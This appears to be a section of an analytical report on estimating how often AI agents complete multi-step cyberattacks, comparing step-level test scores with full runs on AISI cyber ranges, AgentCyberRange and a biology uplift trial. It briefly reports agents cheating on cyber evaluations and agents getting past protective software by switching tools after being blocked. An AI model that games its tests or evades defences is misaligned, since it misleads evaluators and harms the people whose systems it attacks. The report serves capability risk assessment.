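The argument is strongest for a step that every route includes and that attackers can't buy or delegate, such as obtaining a very scarce material. If the step requires a skill, the argument may hold only until the next model is released. Gemini 2.5 solved six of the 12 hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved five more, so an argument based on the six that Gemini 2.5 didn't solve would have lost most of its support. Similarly, Gemini 3 Pro's failure on complete attacks doesn't show that later models would fail, since newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI have completed AISI's simulated attacks from start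 to finish.

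## Step-based predictions compared with full runs

Testing a composition rule directly requires step success rates and full runs of the same chain, by the same agent, under the same conditions. Højmark and colleagues did this on ten short tasks, and their milestone estimates were accurate as long as they counted only successes by the planned route. Comparisons for real attack chains are rougher because the step results usually come from other tasks, larger budgets or easier starting points.

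### Thirty-two steps at 73%

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level isolated challenges. If it had the same chance at each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, with independent steps and one try at each, it would complete the attack with probability

0.73^32 = 0.00004

or about 4 in 100,000. In AISI's full runs it finished 3 times in 10, which is about 7,000 times as often.

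The challenges are a poor substitute for the steps, so this comparison isn't a fair test of multiplying step success rates. AISI's expert level corresponds to ten or more years of experience, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* But the range's 32 steps take a human expert about 20 hours in total, or less than 40 minutes each on average, and many are probably routine.

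Other isolated tasks lead to the opposite prediction. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and a step success rate of 100% would predict that every full run succeeds. But if AISI ran each task five times, 30 passes in a row would be consistent with a true rate as low as 90.5% (at a one-sided confidence level of 95%), which would give a 32-step run only a 4% chance of success (0.905^32).

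The calculation also ignores retries. An agent on the range can try a step again after a failure, and a few independent tries per step would change the prediction enormously:

| Tries at each step | Chance of passing a step | Chance of passing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.00004 |
| 2 | 0.927 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.980 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.995 | 0.84 |

The observed 0.3 lies between the results for two and three tries, but easier steps would explain it equally well. The token budgets suggest that easier steps are the main reason. In the isolated tests, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for each expert challenge. A run on the range had 100 million tokens for all 32 steps, or about 3 million per step. With so many fewer tokens, the agent should have done worse on the steps than on the challenges if both were equally hard.

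In principle, dependence between steps could also produce a large gap. With a marginal success rate of 0.73 at every step, the Fréchet bounds allow any end-to-end probability from 0 to 0.73. But all ten runs used the same model against the same network, so any dependence must come from what happened during a run, such as finding a useful password early.

### What three successes in ten runs imply

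Finishing 3 runs in 10 implies an average step success rate of 0.3^(1/32), or 96.3%, which already includes the effects of retries and dependence. The table does the same calculation for other results on the range, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Runs finished | Model | End-to-end interval | Implied step rate | Interval for the step rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | Kimi K3 | 0.3–45% | 93.1% | 83.0–97.5% |
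| 3 of 10 | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | 7–65% | 96.3% | 91.9–98.7% |
| 6 of 10 | Later version of Mythos Preview | 26–88% | 98.4% | 95.9–99.6% |

Three successes in ten full runs are consistent with end-to-end probabilities that differ by a factor of almost ten, but the implied step rates differ by only seven percentage points. Multiplying 32 step rates magnifies errors, so taking the 32nd root shrinks them. A step-based prediction for Mythos Preview would need an average step rate within a few points of the true one even to land inside the wide interval from the full runs.

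The later version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested a few weeks after the first, may not be twice as good at this attack. If two equally good models each ran ten times, their success counts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Some of the improvement is probably real, though, because the later version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before.

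The average number of completed steps shows whether a constant step rate is plausible. If every step has an independent 96.3% chance of success and any failure ends the run, the probability of completing at least k steps is 0.963^k. Adding these probabilities for k from 1 to 32 gives the expected number of completed steps:

0.963 + 0.963^2 + … + 0.963^32 ≈ 18

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs. The three finished runs account for 96 of the 220 steps completed, so the other seven averaged nearly 18. If the success rate were the same at every step, those seven would have averaged about 12.

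The failures may therefore be concentrated at a few hard steps. Suppose every run completes the first 18 steps, only 30% of runs pass the next one, and those runs always finish. The average would be 0.3 × 32 + 0.7 × 18 = 22.2, almost exactly the observed figure, even though no step would have a 96% success rate. Ten runs can't establish that the failures are concentrated, since with a constant step success rate the failed runs would get that far about 6% of the time.

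Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps and finished none of its ten runs, provides some further evidence. A constant step success rate of 95.3% would also give an average of 16 steps, but 22% of runs would then be expected to finish, and the chance of no finishes in ten runs would be only about 9%. Average progress can evidently be a misleading guide to completion, and here it would have made the weaker model look more dangerous than it was.

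More full runs would settle much of this. About 50 would usually be enough to tell a true success rate of 30% from a predicted 15%. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 50 runs would cost a little over $4,000, not counting the cost of building the range.

### Models with similar isolated scores

Scores on isolated tasks can also overstate how well one model will do compared with another. AISI gave 70 such tasks to two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

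GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI says the progress curves can't show whether it lacked a particular skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI also treats the comparison on its ranges as weaker evidence than the isolated tasks because it has few ranges.

A simpler explanation doesn't require models to have any special weakness in long tasks. If one model has a 95% success rate at each of 32 steps and another has 93%, their chances of completing all 32 are 19% and 10%. AISI made five attempts at each of its 70 tasks, or 350 per model, so a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. Two models can therefore look equal on isolated tasks even if one is about twice as likely to complete the attack.

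### Less effort on each part of a larger task

An agent may also put less effort into a step when it is part of a larger task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, using simulated building blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%.

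The researchers first tested the parts of each task separately. These included estimating the height of a block, listing possible arrangements, picking the best one and building it. They then simulated the whole task 10,000 times, drawing the errors at each part from the separate tests, to predict how well a model would do if it used its abilities fully. This is a better composition rule than multiplying pass rates, because it allows for the size of each error. They compared the prediction with the model's actual result:

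goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

Here "random" is the result of choosing blocks or arrangements at random. A model that does as well as predicted scores 1. For example, if the predicted tower height is 18 cm, random choice gives 15 cm, and the model builds a 17 cm tower, the model scores 0.67.

Most of the eight models fell short of the prediction on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They did about as well as predicted when they knew the block heights and had to plan and build two equal towers, but they seemed to fall slightly short when they had to measure the blocks first. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect when they only had to build an arrangement, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it.

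Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring its height was only the first part of a larger task. This matters because the measurement errors are large. Suppose two blocks are 9 cm and 8 cm tall. A model has about a 20% chance of picking the shorter one as the taller after one measurement of each, but a 5% chance after four measurements of each. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure the blocks again, but it continued without doing so.

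The length of the text the models had to read doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the same parts one by one in a single conversation, they generally did better than on the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but didn't close the gap.

Everitt and colleagues measured tower height rather than a pass rate, so their scores can't be used to correct the probability of an attack. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, and they left out models that reason before answering because these often invented the results of their own actions. They also excluded unfinished runs, which probably makes the shortfall look smaller than it was. But the same problem could affect tests from a prepared start. An agent that has to complete only one step may check its work more carefully than it would in the middle of an attack, even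 if the starting position is otherwise realistic.

### Finding a weakness before using it

Many isolated cybersecurity tests show the agent where to look, while an attacker has to find the weakness first. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measures how much difference this makes. Its benchmark has 110 security weaknesses in 15 real web applications, and eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Only 43 of these belong to an attack chain, and the rest are decoys. The researchers tested six AI systems three times on every application and network.

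The best system was GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. These are its average success rates:

| | No hints | Detailed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in web applications | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Tasks inside company networks | 31.7% | 46.3% |

For the web applications, the detailed hints gave the addresses of the vulnerable pages and the type of weakness on each. If we treat 33.0% as the chance that the agent exploits a weakness it has found, the chain rule implies that the agent found about half of the weaknesses, since 0.49 × 0.330 = 0.161. A test that pointed out each weakness would overstate the agent's success rate by a factor of about two. If the same overstatement occurred at three steps of an attack, the product of the step success rates would be almost nine times too high.

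The agent did worse on weaknesses deeper in an application. Liu and colleagues measured depth as the number of interactions needed to reach a weakness from the starting page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the weaknesses two interactions away but only 11% of those six away. We would expect this drop if each further interaction succeeded about 75% of the time, though the deeper weaknesses may also have been harder to recognise or exploit.

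Some attacks failed because the agents didn't do the work linking one step to the next. In one network, they took over the first machine but didn't search it systematically for the passwords needed for the next stage. Separate tests of the later stages would have supplied those passwords. A system designed for security testing failed on the same cases.

Results also varied greatly between the eight networks. The best agents took over almost everything in some and got no further than the entry point in others. A success rate measured on one of them may therefore be a poor estimate for another network.

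These scores count separate weaknesses and tasks, and a system can complete a large share of them without finishing an attack chain, so none of the scores is an end-to-end success rate. Liu and colleagues also tested attacks on web applications separately from attacks inside company networks, so their results don't show how often an agent could do one and then the other. Their study is evidence that common kinds of step test give scores that are too high, but they didn't directly test a prediction made by multiplying those scores.

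### Separate laboratory tasks and the whole sequence

Active Site's randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory measured both separate tasks and completion of a sequence. The main outcome in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* was completion of three core tasks, beginning with cell culture:

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
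| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed all three, among those who completed cell culture | 7.5% | 11.9% |

In the AI group, 53 people completed cell culture and 4 of them also completed the other two tasks, compared with 42 and 5 in the other group. The last row is calculated from these counts. If AI had helped with cell culture and made no difference to the other tasks, we would expect about six people in the AI group to complete all three instead of four. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that success at cell culture failed to carry over to the full sequence.

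The researchers also used results from all the tasks to estimate how AI affected the chance of completing the sequence. Their statistical model assumed that AI's effects on different tasks were related and that some people were better than others at all the tasks. With this model, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the sequence by 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). A direct comparison of the two groups gives 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62). Including the step data made the estimate much more precise, but only if the assumption about related effects is right.

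Forecasts of how many people would complete the whole sequence were too high. Subject experts and forecasters with strong records predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete it, and the researchers had assumed even higher rates when planning the trial. Yet novices did much better at cell culture than the researchers expected. The underestimate for that one task would not have helped predict whether forecasts for the whole sequence were too high or too low.

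The sequence was also easier than a real project. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* notes that participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous workflow, and didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The completion rates therefore probably overestimate how often novices would succeed if they had to do everything themselves.

### What the cyber ranges leave out

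The Last Ones and Cooling Tower leave out initial access, active defenders and any penalty for setting off alerts.

The right correction for initial access depends on whether the networks that are easy to enter are also easy to attack from inside. Suppose that half of all companies are weakly defended. An attacker gets into 40% of these and then succeeds 60% of the time, as the later version of Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones. At the other half, the attacker gets in 10% of the time and then succeeds 5% of the time. The overall probability is

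0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.12

The average chance of getting in is 0.25. Multiplying it by the 0.6 from the range gives 0.15, which is too high because the range represents only the weak companies. Multiplying it by 0.325, the average chance of success from inside, gives about 0.08, which is too low because most attackers who get in are at weak companies.

If active defenders have a 2% chance of noticing the attacker and ending the attack at each of 32 steps, an end-to-end success probability of 0.6 falls to 0.31. With a 5% chance, it falls to 0.12. A fast agent may finish before anyone responds, so the chance of being stopped depends on the defenders' speed as well as on how many alerts they receive.

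Without penalties for alerts, an agent has no reason to avoid triggering them. It might use quieter methods against a real company, so an evaluator who counted the alerts in its transcripts might overestimate how often defenders would catch it. But quieter methods may also work less often. If they lowered the average step success rate from 98.4% to 97%, the end-to-end success probability would drop from 0.6 to 0.38, even if nobody noticed the attack.

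Some of the networks that Liu and colleagues built have defences, including protective software, decoy services that record intrusions, and an AI agent that plays the defender. The attacking agents sometimes got past the protective software by changing their tools after it blocked them. They also repeatedly set off the decoy services and left warnings in the logs, which could have ended a real attack.

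An artificial range also guarantees that the attack is possible. In AISI's ranges, experts arrange the weaknesses into a chain that leads to the goal, but a real network may have no complete route. If only half of all networks had such a route, an attacker's average success rate would be half the rate on the range. Real networks may also have unplanned routes, which would raise the average.

Agents can also succeed on a range by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If six of ten runs succeeded, but two of those six depended on a trick that works only in the test, the success rate for real attacks would be 4 in 10.

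The token limit and the lack of human help make the estimate too low. They may matter more than the missing defences for a small company that nobody is monitoring, but probably less for a well-protected one.

### Sources of error and their direction

The direction given for each error assumes that the rest of the estimate is right. "Product" means an estimate made by multiplying step success rates, and "range result" means an estimate that uses the success rate from a cyber range as the probability that a real attack succeeds.

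| Estimate | Source of error | Direction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The isolated tasks are harder than the steps | Too low | 0.004% predicted from expert challenges, 30% observed |
| Product | It leaves out retries | Too low | With two tries at each of 32 steps, 0.004% becomes 9% |
| Product | Some targets are weak at every step | Too low | 0.03 instead of 0.30 for five steps |
| Product | It leaves out another route | Too low | 0.227 instead of 0.318 with a second way past C |
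| Product | It leaves out a necessary step | Too high | 0.227 instead of 0.136 with step F |
| Product | The tests show the agent where the weakness is | Too high | 33.0% with hints, 16.1% without |
| Product | The agent works more carefully on a single step | Too high | Models measured blocks more often when that was the whole task |
| Product | The tests start from unusually good positions | Too high | 0.227 instead of 0.178 if half the positions at D are messy |
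| Range result | The attacker is already in the network | Too high | 0.6 becomes 0.12 if getting in works one time in five |
| Range result | Nobody is defending the network | Too high | 0.6 becomes 0.31 with a 2% chance of being stopped at each step |
| Range result | The agent cheats | Too high | 6 in 10 becomes 4 in 10 if two successes depended on cheating |
| Range result | The attacker has a larger budget or human help | Too low | Mythos Preview was still progressing at the token limit |
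| Range result | There are only a few runs | Either | 3 successes in 10 are consistent with 7% to 65% |
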